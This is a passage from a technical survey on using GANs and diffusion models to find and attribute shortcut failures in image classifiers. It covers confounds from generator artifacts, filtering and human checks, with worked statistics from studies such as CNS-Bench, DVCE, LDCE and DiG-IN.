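Even when the picture still shows the class, an edit may have changed more than its description mentions. In an example from Dunn and colleagues, the attack altered the numbers at all 18 stages of BigGAN to change the label of a volcano picture to "goldfish". The sky became darker, lava erupted, and a rocky outcrop appeared in the foreground. The curve of the volcano flattened slightly, and the textures of the trees, rocks and cloud changed. The picture alone doesn't show which of these changes mattered, though lava is the obvious candidate because it is roughly the colour of a goldfish.

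Altering only some of BigGAN's stages helps a little in identifying which feature changed the classifier's label. The early stages mostly control shapes and large objects, and the late ones mostly control edges and textures. Each group of six stages controls many features, however, so if altering the early group changes the label, a researcher learns that coarse features were enough to change it, but not which ones.

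Diffusion models have the same problem. The usual way to add snow to a picture is to add "in snow" to the prompt, but this can rearrange the whole scene. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this by training a small set of extra weights for Stable Diffusion for each of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes, such as heavy snow or cartoon style. The weights act as a slider, and a higher setting should produce more snow, for example. The slider stays off for the first quarter of the noise removal, when the picture's layout forms, so the edit mostly affects appearance.

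The table combines three of their measurements. The first percentage column comes from a labelled set of snow and cartoon images before any filtering. The other two come from the finished benchmark, after a filter removed suspected out-of-class images.

| Slider strength | Images that clearly show the class | Images in which people clearly saw the change | Accuracy of a ResNet50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
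| 0 | 100% | – | 91% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | – | 90% |
| 1 | 98.0% | 24% | 89% |
| 1.5 | 92.4% | 49% | 85% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 76% | 80% |
| 2.5 | 71.1% | 84% | 72% |

The first row is 100% because Dünkel and colleagues kept only starting images that passed automatic checks. By the last row, 29% of the images show the class only partly or not at all. The slider should change only the weather or the style, but at high settings it also damages the object. Suppose a classifier failed on all the damaged images and on 5% of the valid ones at every setting, so that snow itself made no difference. If the damaged images weren't filtered out, the classifier's measured failure rate would rise from 5% to about 32%.

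The first column may even be too favorable. To save labelling work, Dünkel and colleagues accepted an image without showing it to a person if two image classifiers labelled it correctly and CLIP matched it to the class name. That rule is not very safe, given the 53 images that Dunn and colleagues' judges rejected.

Low settings have the opposite problem, because the intended change is often hard to see. At strength 1, people clearly saw it in only 24% of the images. If snow is being added and a classifier first fails at that strength, it would count as failing because of snow, even though a person might not be sure there is any in most of the images. Raising the strength by half a point also made the image match the description of the change better, according to CLIP, in only 73% of cases.

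An edit to an image's style can introduce a different class. With cartoon style, many classifiers failed abruptly at a strength of about 1.5, and Dünkel and colleagues suggest that this could be because "comic book" is itself an ImageNet class. If so, "comic book" was a defensible label for the edited fox, and a shortcut didn't cause the failure. They acknowledge that the sliders don't remove every confounder, so the intended change is not always the reason for a failure.

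An image generator can change details that the prompt doesn't mention. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, gave the same prompts to four recent generators and described the resulting images in words. A simple program could identify the generator up to 69% of the time from the descriptions of style alone, and up to 72% from those of the background, compared with 25% by guessing, although the prompts had specified neither. One of the four, Qwen-Image, also drew clearly larger objects than the others. If a generator usually puts a certain object against a certain background, a researcher who changes the object also changes the background, and may attribute the background's effect to the object.

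### Traces that people do not see

Generated images also carry statistical patterns that few people notice. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that most classifiers trained to tell real images from those of diffusion models were right more than 98% of the time. In a control with two sets of images from the same generator, accuracy dropped to about 50%, so the method doesn't find differences where none exist.

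Classifiers easily separated two diffusion models of similar quality but different design, while people did no better than guessing. People noticed the difference in quality between the smallest and largest versions of one model, but the classifiers mostly did poorly, scoring 57% to 75%, so two sizes of the same generator probably leave mostly the same traces in their images.

Newer generators also leave identifiable traces in their images. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, a ResNet50 correctly identified which of four generators had made each test image, although the test prompts used classes absent from its training data. On pairs of generators, 69 people averaged 63% accuracy, and a one-sentence hint about what to look for raised this to 72%. A small network given only 38 texture measurements reached 99.8%. The ResNet50 was still right 85% of the time when Peng and colleagues shrank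 every image to two by two pixels, so some of the signal must lie in overall colour and brightness.

All of these classifiers had learned to detect the source of an image. An ordinary classifier has learned to name the object, and the question is whether generator traces change its answer. Information about the source does reach networks that weren't trained to detect it. You and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of a network that had learned from unlabelled ImageNet photographs, and it separated real images from generated ones with up to 92% accuracy. But a network can contain information that doesn't affect its answers.

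The best evidence against a large effect is that classifiers often do well on generated images. To build *ImageNet-D*, a set of test images made with Stable Diffusion, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) first generated a large pool of images showing objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials. CLIP labelled 94% to 96% of the pool correctly, against 75% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Every image in the pool carried whatever traces Stable Diffusion leaves, so those traces can't have misled CLIP very often. However, Stable Diffusion processes its prompts with a text encoder of the same family as CLIP, and it tends to produce clear, typical objects. Both would raise the score even if the traces did some harm.

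Results for ordinary classifiers are more mixed. Dünkel and colleagues found that a ResNet50 labelled 68% of plain Stable Diffusion images correctly, and 74% when they replaced the class names in the prompts with new "words" fitted to ImageNet photographs. Out-of-class images, ambiguous class names and traces could all contribute to the remaining failures. After filtering, the same kind of network reached 91% on unedited images, so traces can have caused at most 9% of these images to fail. This limit is useful for checking claims of a large effect, but it is too loose to test an effect on 0.72% of images.

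One result suggests that the generator has some influence on apparent shortcuts. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers only on generated images and tested them on photographs. These classifiers fell furthest behind those trained on photographs when they could use only small patches of texture. The gap was much narrower with depth maps, which keep shapes but remove colour and texture. The textures that generators give a class therefore differ slightly from those in photographs, which should matter to a classifier that relies on texture. But this experiment tested classifiers trained on generated images, whereas an attack shows generated images to a classifier trained on photographs.

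A more direct test would be to run real photographs through the part of a diffusion model that compresses and rebuilds images. This would add some of the generator's texture while leaving the content almost unchanged, so any change in label would come from the generator's traces. However, the test would reveal the effect of only some of those traces. When Peng and colleagues ran all their images through the same compress-and-rebuild model, their classifier still identified the original generator more than 99% of the time.

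A generator trace that is equally strong in every image will often cancel out when a researcher compares two prompts. It becomes a problem when it is stronger under one prompt than the other, or when an attack amplifies it. A search through the latent keeps whatever raises the score for the wrong label, so if a faint texture raises that score, the search will strengthen it. This is one way a hidden motif could arise.

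### What the generator rarely draws

Metzen and colleagues measured how little an image generator's output can vary. They prompted Stable Diffusion 40,000 times with "An image of a car" and used CLIP to sort the results into 100 combinations of colour, background and body type. An even spread would have put 1% of the images in each combination, but at least one combination made up less than 0.01% and may not have appeared at all. When they wrote the combinations into the prompts, each made up at least 0.5% of the images.

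A method that generates images from a plain prompt and studies the failures can't find a weakness that exists only in the missing combinations. Writing the details into the prompt solves this only for details that someone has thought of and can put into words. Metzen and colleagues say that arrangements of objects in a scene are hard to describe in a prompt. They also warn that if a generator can't draw people from some marginalized group, their method won't detect that a classifier fails on that group.

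With short prompts, newer image generators seem to cover less of the range of real photographs than older ones. Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared thirteen generators released between 2022 and 2025 and found that classifiers trained on images from the newer ones did worse on real photographs, although the images looked better and followed the prompts more closely. They also measured coverage, the share of real photographs that have at least one generated image close by in CLIP's embedding space. The newer generators concentrate on a narrower, more polished range of pictures. Detailed captions helped the classifiers, but coverage stayed low. Someone who switches to a newer generator to search for rare failures may therefore find fewer of them.

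GANs have a similar weakness, as Dunn and colleagues note about their own method. GANs tend to leave out some of the variety in their training photographs, and it isn't clear that every change a researcher cares about can be made by changing a GAN's internal numbers.

The result also depends on which of these numbers the search may alter. Dunn and colleagues measured how large an alteration they needed, on average, to get the wrong label they wanted. When they altered only the first six stages of BigGAN, fooling an ordinary ResNet50 took 89 units and fooling one trained to resist pixel attacks took 33. When they altered only the last six, the figures were 7.4 and 141, respectively. A researcher who tested only the early stages would conclude that the ordinary network is sturdier, and one who tested only the late stages would conclude the reverse. Each would be right about the features they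 tested but wrong to report the result as a general property of the classifier.

### Filters and human checks

*ImageNet-D* illustrates why the failures need checking. To make a difficult test set, Zhang and colleagues kept only the images that four classifiers all got wrong. This concentrates bad pictures even more than collecting the failures of a single classifier, because all four will miss a spatula that the generator left out, while genuine mistakes often differ from one classifier to the next. Suppose that in the invented example all four fail together on only 1% of the valid images. That leaves about 10 genuine failures and 20 bad pictures, so two thirds of the collection would be generator errors.

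Zhang and colleagues therefore had people check the images, first graduate students and then 679 paid workers, who agreed with one another 91% of the time. Hidden test questions showed whether the workers were paying attention. The final set has 4,835 images. Workers could accept an image if they recognized the object or if it could serve the purpose of the named one. The second condition is generous, since a bowl-shaped object that could be used as a ladle may pass, and a classifier that calls it a bowl then counts as wrong.

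The very low scores on *ImageNet-D* also reflect how Zhang and colleagues selected the images more than how the generator made them. One version of CLIP scored 68% on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 22% on *ImageNet-D*, but only 11% on ImageNet photographs selected by the same rule.

People can't check hundreds of thousands of images, so Dünkel and colleagues built an automatic filter that makes four comparisons. Two use CLIP to check whether the image still fits the class name, with and without the intended change. The other two check whether the edited image still resembles the unedited one, once in CLIP's embedding space and once in that of DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels. The filter discards an image if at least two of the four comparisons fail. On images labelled by people, it caught 88% of the out-of-class ones and wrongly discarded 12% of the others. A filter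 that used only CLIP's comparison with text caught 90% but wrongly discarded 36%.

If the four-part filter worked equally well in the invented example, it would leave about 2 of the 20 bad pictures and about 43 of the 49 genuine failures. Bad pictures would then make up 5% of the total instead of 29%.

The filter's errors matter too, because it tends to discard the difficult images that a classifier is likely to fail on. When the filter used only CLIP, a ResNet50 seemed to handle snow and cartoon style better than it did on the human-labelled images. Worse, if the filter relies on the same shortcut as the target classifier, it will discard the images that would reveal the shortcut. For example, a filter that recognizes cows by the grass would reject images of cows on a beach. Dünkel and colleagues left networks trained on ImageNet out of their filter to reduce this risk, but CLIP and DINOv2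 may still have learned some of the same associations from other photographs.

In a final check, two people looked at each of 300 random images from the finished benchmark, and 3 were found to be out of class. That 1% isn't negligible for a good classifier. The ResNet50 in the table fails on 9% of the unedited images, so if the bad images are evenly spread and it fails on all of them, they make up about a ninth of its failures. For the best networks in the benchmark, which fail on 6%, the share would be a sixth.

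A careful person can recognize when the generator has produced a truck instead of a van, or a lump instead of a saxophone. Checking only the failures is enough to clean up a collection of them, but estimating p also requires checking a sample of the images the classifier got right, since some of those may be out of class too. People are less reliable with unfamiliar classes and with objects that show only some features of the class, and they can't judge images the generator never produced.

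Human judges will also miss most of the changes that a generator makes alongside the intended edit. If it adds a flower to a picture of a fly and also makes the fly's body more bee-like, a judge asked whether the picture shows a fly would correctly accept it, but the classifier's error would still be attributed to the flower.

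## Diffusion edits steered by the classifier

When an attack runs through a GAN, the target classifier scores a finished image and the search then adjusts the latent. A diffusion model generates an image in steps, so a classifier can influence every step. A researcher can also start from a real photograph and change only part of it, which should leave the generator less room to introduce artifacts. But several networks act on each step, which makes it harder to tell which one caused a change.

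### Classifier guidance

At noise level t, a diffusion model trains on the mixture

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

where x₀ is the photograph, ε is the random noise, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. The network receives x_t and learns to estimate ε. When the model generates a picture, this estimate yields a proposal μ at each step for a slightly cleaner image, and a program draws the next image at random from a narrow range around μ. After a few hundred steps, a clean picture is left.

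Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used a classifier to steer this process towards a class y:

$$x_{t-1}\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu+s\,\Sigma\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t),\;\Sigma\big)$$

Here p(y | x_t) is the classifier's score for y on the current noisy image. The gradient ∇ is the rate at which the logarithm of that score changes with each pixel. Σ is the spread of the random draw, and s is the guidance scale. Each step moves the proposal slightly in the direction that raises the classifier's score, and s sets how far. If y is the wrong label for the picture, this becomes an attack. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) points out that all classifier-guided sampling can be read as a gradient-based attack on the classifier.

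At s = 0 the classifier has no effect on the generator. For larger values, s times the gradient of log p equals the gradient of log pˢ, so the pictures follow the diffusion model's distribution weighted by the classifier's score to the power s. If the classifier gives one possible picture a score of 0.9 for "corgi" and another 0.6, guidance favours the first by a factor of 1.5 at s = 1 and about 58 at s = 10.

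Dhariwal and Nichol compared s = 1 and s = 10 on a diffusion model trained on ImageNet without class labels. At s = 1, the classifier gave the finished pictures a probability of around 50% for the desired class, but people looking at them didn't see that class. At s = 10, the probability rose to nearly 100%, and the pictures meant to show corgis did look like corgis. The share of generated images that resemble real photographs also rose, from 56% to 76%, but the share of real photographs that resemble some generated image fell from 65% to 44%.

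Both small and large values of the guidance scale s can mislead someone looking for shortcuts. When s is small, the image mostly shows what the generator would have drawn anyway, and the classifier's score may depend on something nobody sees. When s is large, the images cluster near the few that the classifier scores highest, so a cue that matters only in less typical images probably won't appear.

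### Visual counterfactuals

A visual counterfactual is an edited version of an image, changed as little as possible so that the classifier changes its answer. To be useful, it must also look realistic. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who would have called an animal a zebra instead of a horse if it had had black and white stripes. A classifier that switches from "horse" to "zebra" when an edit adds stripes is using a sensible feature, but one that switches when the edit turns the meadow into savannah may be using a shortcut.

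*Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) edits pixels directly so that a generative model does not determine which changes are meaningful. This avoids generator artifacts, but the method works only on robust classifiers, which are trained to resist pixel attacks. Most classifiers in use are not robust, because robust classifiers are less accurate.

Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues wanted edits for any ImageNet classifier. Their method, DVCE, works as follows:

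1. It adds noise to a photograph up to the halfway point of a 200-step process, which destroys the details and keeps the rough layout.
2. It removes the noise step by step. At each step it first estimates what the clean image will look like and shows the classifier this estimate, because an ordinary classifier has never seen noisy images.
3. It shifts each step in the direction that raises the score for the new class, and also in the direction that reduces the pixel-by-pixel difference from the original photograph.

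The method scales both directions to a fixed strength, so the same settings work for different photographs and classifiers.

Diffusion edits guided by an ordinary classifier can still fool it with little visible change, as pixel attacks do. When Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues guided the process with a Swin Transformer, a photograph of a ladybug hardly changed, yet the classifier classified it as a weevil with 99% confidence. This probably happens because guidance adds the gradient to the image itself, even in the last steps, when the diffusion model has little opportunity left to remove a faint pattern. In a search through a GAN's latent space, every change has to pass through the generator.

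### The cone in DVCE

The gradients of robust classifiers tend to describe changes that people can see. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) reports that human raters clearly preferred pictures guided by a robust classifier to pictures guided by an ordinary one, with the class and the random seed held constant. DVCE therefore brings in a robust ResNet50 as an auxiliary classifier. At each step it takes the auxiliary classifier's gradient and projects it onto a cone around the target classifier's gradient. The cone contains all directions within 30° of the target's gradient. If the auxiliary gradient already lies inside, the method uses it as it is. If not, the method uses the direction on the edge of the cone that is nearest to it:

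$$u=\cos(30^\circ)\,v+\sin(30^\circ)\,w_\perp$$

v is the target's gradient, scaled to length 1. w⊥ is the part of the auxiliary gradient at right angles to v, also scaled to length 1. A small step along u always raises the target's score, because u is less than 90° from v. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues argue that this removes noise from the target's gradient while staying close to it.

With the cone, the method produced recognizable edits for three ordinary ImageNet classifiers, some of which suggested shortcuts. Edits towards "bee" added flowers but no bee, and edits towards "tiger cat" added a tiger's face. The training photographs may explain both, since many pictures of bees show flowers much larger than the bee, and the "tiger cat" class contains pictures of tigers.

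### Which classifier drew the flowers?

Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, object that edits made this way can't be attributed to the target classifier alone. A 256 by 256 pixel image has 196,608 values, and two unrelated directions in a space that large are almost always nearly perpendicular. They measured the angle between the two gradients while editing 100 images, and about 97.7% of the pairs were more than 60° apart. The auxiliary gradient therefore almost never falls inside the cone, and nearly every step mixes the two classifiers.

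The target has the larger weight in the mixture, 0.87 (the cosine of 30°) against 0.5 for the auxiliary classifier, but these weights don't measure how visible each part is to a person. The target's share is mostly the fine pattern that changed the ladybug's label without changing the ladybug, whereas the auxiliary classifier's share consists of coherent shapes. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues' test of different angles fits this reading. With a cone of 15° or less, the edits often showed no features of the new class. Such features appeared in all the images only from 30° upwards, where the auxiliary classifier has more influence.

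They also replaced the auxiliary classifier with two other robust models and found that this changed the edits no more than changing the random seed did. This shows that the choice of robust model matters little. It doesn't show that the target has much influence, because three robust models trained on ImageNet may agree about what a bee picture contains.

Switching off one network at a time is a better test. Farid and colleagues removed the target classifier from DVCE, so that only the robust classifier guided the edits. Judging from example images, they concluded that the target classifier had only a limited effect on the result.

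Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*. They generated 92,400 edits, with and without the cone, using seven networks as targets, one of which had random weights. They then tested whether other trained classifiers assigned each edited image to the new class. The table gives the results for four of the networks on pairs of similar classes, such as cheetah and leopard. The ranges cover the results from these other classifiers.

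| Target of the edit | Target gives the new label (with the cone) | Other classifiers give the new label, with the cone | Other classifiers give the new label, without the cone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust ResNet50 | 84% | 66–76% | 65–76% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 1–20% |
| Swin Transformer | 90% | 30–64% | 1–28% |
| Random network | 0% | 14–23% | 0–4% |

The last row is the most useful. A random network has learned nothing about leopards, but a trained classifier recognized a leopard in roughly a fifth of the edits steered by one. Without the cone, this almost never happened, so the leopards must have come from the auxiliary classifier. The last cell also serves as a test with almost no guidance, because a random network's gradient carries no information about the class. In that test, the diffusion model rarely drew the new class.

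The same numbers give a rough idea of how much ConvNeXt, an ordinary classifier, contributed to its own edits. The Swin Transformer recognized the new class in 54% of ConvNeXt's edits and in 14% of the random network's. The robust ResNet50 recognized it in 28% and 21%. The auxiliary classifier could therefore account for between a quarter and three quarters of the recognizable edits, depending on which classifier is used to evaluate them. This range is rough because the figures come from only six pairs of classes and vary a lot between them, but it does rule out that ConvNeXt contributed nothing or that it was solely responsible for the edits.

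Väth and colleagues suggest discarding every edit that the target itself doesn't assign to the new class. That would remove all the edits made for the random network. The filter is less useful for a real classifier. If the auxiliary classifier steers the edit towards a good leopard, a decent target will classify it as a leopard, and the edit will be kept without showing which features the target relies on.

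Checking edits with other classifiers can also fail if they share the target classifier's shortcut. Väth and colleagues treat an edit as an adversarial example if only the target assigns it the new class, and as a genuine change of class if the other classifiers do too. But all the classifiers that Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues examined associated flowers with "bee" to some extent, so a picture with flowers and no bee could pass this test.

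One observation in the 2022 paper suggests that the target classifier, and not only the auxiliary one, shapes the edits. When the robust ResNet50 was the target, edits towards "Granny Smith", an apple, contained written text. The text did not appear when the Swin Transformer and ConvNeXt were the targets and the same ResNet50 was the auxiliary classifier, though it should have if the auxiliary classifier decided everything. This is limited evidence because it comes from one class, and because the cone weakens the auxiliary classifier's influence, so faint text may have been lost.

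### Replacing the auxiliary classifier with the diffusion model

Farid and colleagues propose LDCE, a method that needs no second classifier. A diffusion model that accepts a class or a prompt can estimate the noise twice, once with the class name and once without. The difference between the two estimates is the direction in which the diffusion model would move the picture to make it fit the class. At each position in the image, LDCE compares this direction with the target's gradient and sets the gradient to zero wherever the two are more than about 50° apart. Only the remaining gradient steers the edit.

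Without this filter, 98.4% of the edits changed the target's label. With it, in the version that uses a class-conditional model, 83.1% did, and the pictures scored as more realistic on a standard measure. Many of the edits that stopped working had presumably relied on faint patterns.

Farid and colleagues say that the filter eliminates confounding elements such as an auxiliary classifier. This seems too strong, because the diffusion model's own representation of the class partly replaces that classifier. If a target classifier relies on a feature that the diffusion model doesn't associate with the class, such as a watermark, the filter will probably remove the evidence of that reliance. The method should be better at finding shortcuts that both networks have learned.

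They did check three findings on photographs. Their edits suggested that a ResNet-50 misclassified young bald eagles because they don't yet have white heads, mistook painted wooden spoons for maracas, and mistook closed-toe sandals for running shoes. They first tried to generate more examples with an image-editing model, but it often didn't follow the instructions, so they collected 50 images of each kind from the internet. The classifier got 88% of the eagles, 74% of the spoons and 48% of the sandals wrong. Retraining its last layer on half of these images reduced the errors on the other half by 40%, 32% and 16%, respectively. The errors clearly occur on real images, but testing whether the missing white head causes the eagle errors would require a comparison with adult eagles in similar scenes, since young eagles also have different body plumage.

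### Optimizing the inputs of Stable Diffusion

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) returns to searching through the generator's inputs. It uses a denoising process with no random draws after the start, so the picture depends only on Stable Diffusion's inputs: the starting noise, the encoding of the prompt, and the encoding of an empty prompt. DiG-IN allows the last two to differ at every step. The search then runs as it does with a GAN, except that the program has to compute gradients back through every denoising step.

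DiG-IN has no auxiliary classifier, and the classifier's gradient never changes the picture directly, so every change has to be something that Stable Diffusion can draw from some input. The method isn't limited to prompts that people can write, so it can produce pictures that are difficult to describe. However, the numbers it optimizes need not correspond to any words, and the pictures may not resemble what Stable Diffusion draws from ordinary prompts.

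The generator's own associations still affect the results, and in visual counterfactuals they do so before the classifier has any influence. DiG-IN first has a captioning model describe the photograph. It then replaces the old class name in the caption with the new one, for example changing "a dog on a beach" to "a cat on a beach", and has Stable Diffusion make the corresponding edit while keeping the layout. The first version of the cat therefore comes entirely from Stable Diffusion. DiG-IN then adjusts the inputs to raise the classifier's score for the target class and reduce the changes to the background.

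This first version also serves as a control, because it is made without the classifier. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein show such edits and report that they often get a low score from the target and change more than necessary, which is why the method has a second stage. The pair of images is also useful for attribution. Anything already in the first image comes from Stable Diffusion and the captioner, while anything that appears only in the second results from optimizing the target's score, though the generator still determined how it looks and may have changed other attributes along with it.

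### Images on which two classifiers disagree

DiG-IN can also compare two classifiers, f and g. It starts from the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by a class name y, and searches for the picture x that maximizes

$$p_f(y\mid x)-p_g(y\mid x)$$

Both classifiers score the same generated image. If Stable Diffusion generates a misshapen wooden spoon, or leaves a texture that raises the score for "wooden spoon" in every classifier, both scores change and the difference between them stays about the same. A large difference must therefore come from something the two classifiers treat differently.

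The search will still strengthen a generator artifact if the artifact raises f's score and not g's, because the formula rewards any difference between the two scores. Using the same generator for both classifiers cancels only the artifacts that affect both equally. The comparison also cancels shortcuts that both classifiers have learned, so if both classified flowers as "bee", it would not show this.

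Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein first compared a robust vision transformer with an ordinary one of the same size. On plain Stable Diffusion images, both mostly gave the right answer with high confidence. The search then produced objects with their usual shapes but smooth, cartoon-like surfaces, and on these the ordinary classifier's confidence fell to zero while the robust one's rose. Earlier work had found by other means that robust classifiers rely more on shape, so here the method recovered a known difference.

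Their second comparison was between a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet and a version of CLIP that classifies an image by finding the class name whose text embedding fits it best. The search produced pictures to which CLIP gave the wrong label:

- waffles, which it called "waffle iron"
- stone arch bridges, which it called "steel arch bridge"
- a spoon lying on a wooden table, which it called "wooden spoon"
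- the words "space bar" in front of a view of outer space, which it called "space bar", the class for the key on a keyboard

In each case CLIP seems to respond to parts of the class name. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein then searched LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images with captions, for pictures matching descriptions such as "an image of a spoon on a wooden table". The real images produced the same errors.

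This is good evidence that the errors don't depend on Stable Diffusion, but the check isn't fully independent. Stable Diffusion's text encoder belongs to the CLIP family, so the generator may confuse "waffle" and "waffle iron" in the same way as the classifier. The LAION-5B search also used a relative of CLIP to choose the pictures, matching images to text embeddings as the classifier does, and the classifier was trained on a subset of LAION's images. Photographs taken for this test or chosen by people would settle the question, and they would be easy to get for a spoon on a wooden table.

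A third comparison, between an ordinary vision transformer and a ConvNeXt, produced images of empty wine glasses that the ConvNeXt labeled "goblet" and the transformer labeled "red wine". Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein count both answers as wrong because the images contain no object from the ImageNet list. The errors are arguably due more to the list than to either classifier, but they would still matter to someone who wants to use the ConvNeXt in a restaurant.

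### When two methods find the same shortcut

An earlier method, which edits pixels directly and uses no image generator, had already suggested that a robust ResNet50 associates "tench", a fish, with human faces and hands, and "white shark" with the bars of a diving cage. Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues found similar features with DVCE. This agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the two methods could have failed separately. The training photographs explain both associations, because anglers hold up their catch and shark photographers work from cages.

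The diffusion model in DVCE learned from those photographs too. Without the earlier result, one could reasonably suspect that it added the hands on its own, because hands usually come with a tench in its training data. BigGAN seems to have learned this association thoroughly, since Dhariwal and Nichol mention that their diffusion model draws a tench with nobody holding it and BigGAN doesn't. The pixel method has no generator, so its agreement with DVCE is evidence against a generator artifact. This evidence doesn't extend to the other classifiers, because the pixel method works only on robust ones.

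*DocVCE* (Saifullah, Agne and colleagues, 2025) edits scanned documents to explain classifiers that sort them by type. It combines classifier guidance with the filter from LDCE, because guidance alone produced adversarial examples here too in the first experiments. Document classifiers often respond to layout and fonts, so guidance tends to alter the whole page. A second stage restores the original patch by patch wherever the new label doesn't depend on the change. This removes many of the generator's incidental changes, but it can't show that a remaining change would matter if it looked different.

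An earlier study with the same lead author found that document classifiers readily learn spurious correlations. It used feature-attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an image contributed to the classifier's answer. If an attribution map and an edited page both pointed to the identification number stamped on a document, that would be evidence against a generator artifact, because attribution methods work on the real scan and don't involve the generator. But many attribution methods use the same gradients that guide the edit, so if those gradients are noisy or misleading at that spot, both methods could be wrong.

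Attribution methods that cover parts of the page and record how the score changes don't use gradients, so their agreement with an edit would be stronger evidence. A better test would be to blank out the number on real scans, blank out an equally large area elsewhere as a control, and compare how often the label changes. If the number is a shortcut, blanking it out should change the label more often than blanking out the control area.

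## Repeating a finding with other generators, real photographs and other classifiers

An error that depends on the generator should disappear when another generator or a camera produces the pictures, and an error that depends on one classifier should disappear when a different classifier labels the same pictures. Wiles and colleagues and Metzen and colleagues both tried repeats of this kind. Most were small, so this section gives the counts.

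### The search with Imagen and Flamingo

The finding about flies on flowers came from a search that needs no access to the inside of the classifier. Wiles and colleagues picked three ImageNet classes at random (Persian cat, fly and crayfish) and chose one wrong label to study for each. The search then works as follows:

1. Imagen draws many images from a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a crayfish (crustacean)".
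2. A program keeps the images that the classifier gets badly wrong, meaning that its three most likely answers include neither the right class nor a close relative. It groups them by wrong label and by similarity.
3. Flamingo, a model that describes images in words, writes captions for the failures. Three hand-written examples show it the style, which is a few short sentences about the subject, its position and the background. The program combines the sentences that best fit each group.
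4. Imagen draws new images from the combined caption, and the program measures how often the classifier fails on them.
5. The program adds each sentence to the plain prompt separately, keeps the most effective one, and tries dropping adjectives. This is how "it is on a yellow flower" became "it is on a flower".

For each measurement, Imagen generated images until the classifier had given the chosen wrong label 20 times. That took about 1.4 million images of plain flies, but only about 2,800 images of flies on flowers.

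| Class | Wrong label | Rate with the plain prompt | Added words | Rate with the added words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persian cat | snow leopard | 0.00022% | "the background is green" | 0.0032% |
| Fly | bee | 0.0014% | "it is on a flower" | 0.72% |
| Crayfish | chainlink fence | 0.00047% | "it is in a net" | 1.73% |

The added words in the last two rows change how this classifier labels Imagen's pictures. Wiles and colleagues repeated both tests in ten separate runs, counting only the classifier's top prediction. The rate rose from zero to 0.58% for flies and from zero to 2.09% for crayfish, and both differences were highly statistically significant.

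The crayfish error differs slightly from the fly error. A net looks like a chainlink fence, so the classifier may be labeling the net instead of the crayfish. Wiles and colleagues describe this as an inability to tell which object is the main subject.

### What Imagen's pictures are like

Imagen's pictures are much easier to classify than photographs. The classifier failed on 0.11% of the plain Persian cats, 0.48% of the flies and 0.93% of the crayfish, compared with 16%, 8% and 18% on ImageNet's test photographs. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen draws more typical, conservative pictures. This affects how to read the 500-fold increase for flies on flowers, because almost anything that makes a picture less typical will multiply a rate that starts near zero.

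Imagen also gets proportions wrong. By one estimate, about 1 in 10,000 crayfish is blue. Wiles and colleagues found 9 blue ones among 100 of Imagen's crayfish, about 900 times too many. They explain that such models mirror the images and captions on the web, where an unusual animal presumably gets photographed more often. So a classifier's failure rate on Imagen's crayfish isn't an estimate of its failure rate on wild crayfish.

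Imagen sometimes draws the wrong object. In a check of 2,000 images from plain prompts for 200 classes, 3.95% did not show the right class, and 1.45% showed something from a different family, such as a maraca instead of an ocarina. Porcupines were the only class it got wrong systematically. The 1.45% rate is twice the rate at which the classifier labeled flies on flowers as "bees", so such mistakes are common enough to matter if they fall on that prompt.

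The search can also miss strong effects, because it starts from what Imagen draws unprompted. The classifier labeled Persian cats walking in snow as "snow leopard" in 0.016% of images, five times the rate for the green background that the search had found. Its overall failure rate on the cats in snow was 8.15%, against 0.64% with the green background. Wiles and colleagues give this as an example of a failure their method is unlikely to discover.

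### Thirty images at a time

Wiles and colleagues repeated the test using the fly and crayfish prompts with and without the added words. They collected 30 images per prompt from each of two other generators, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, and 30 per query from Google's image search. They did not test whether chance could explain the counts, so the last column shows the results of Fisher's exact test on them.

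| Source | What was counted | Plain (of 30) | With the added words (of 30) | One-sided p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DALL-E 2 | flies labelled "bee" | 0 | 9 | 0.001 |
| Google | flies labelled "bee" | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Stable Diffusion | failures on flies | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| DALL-E 2 | crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" | 0 | 4 | 0.056 |
| Google | crayfish labelled "chainlink fence" | 0 | 4 | 0.056 |
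| Stable Diffusion | failures on crayfish | 4 | 16 | 0.001 |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this lopsided if the added words made no difference. The classifier labelled nine of DALL-E 2's 60 fly pictures "bee", and all nine had a flower in the prompt. If the flower were irrelevant, the nine could have been any nine of the 60, and the chance that they all fall in the flower half is

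$$\binom{30}{9}\Big/\binom{60}{9}\approx 0.001$$

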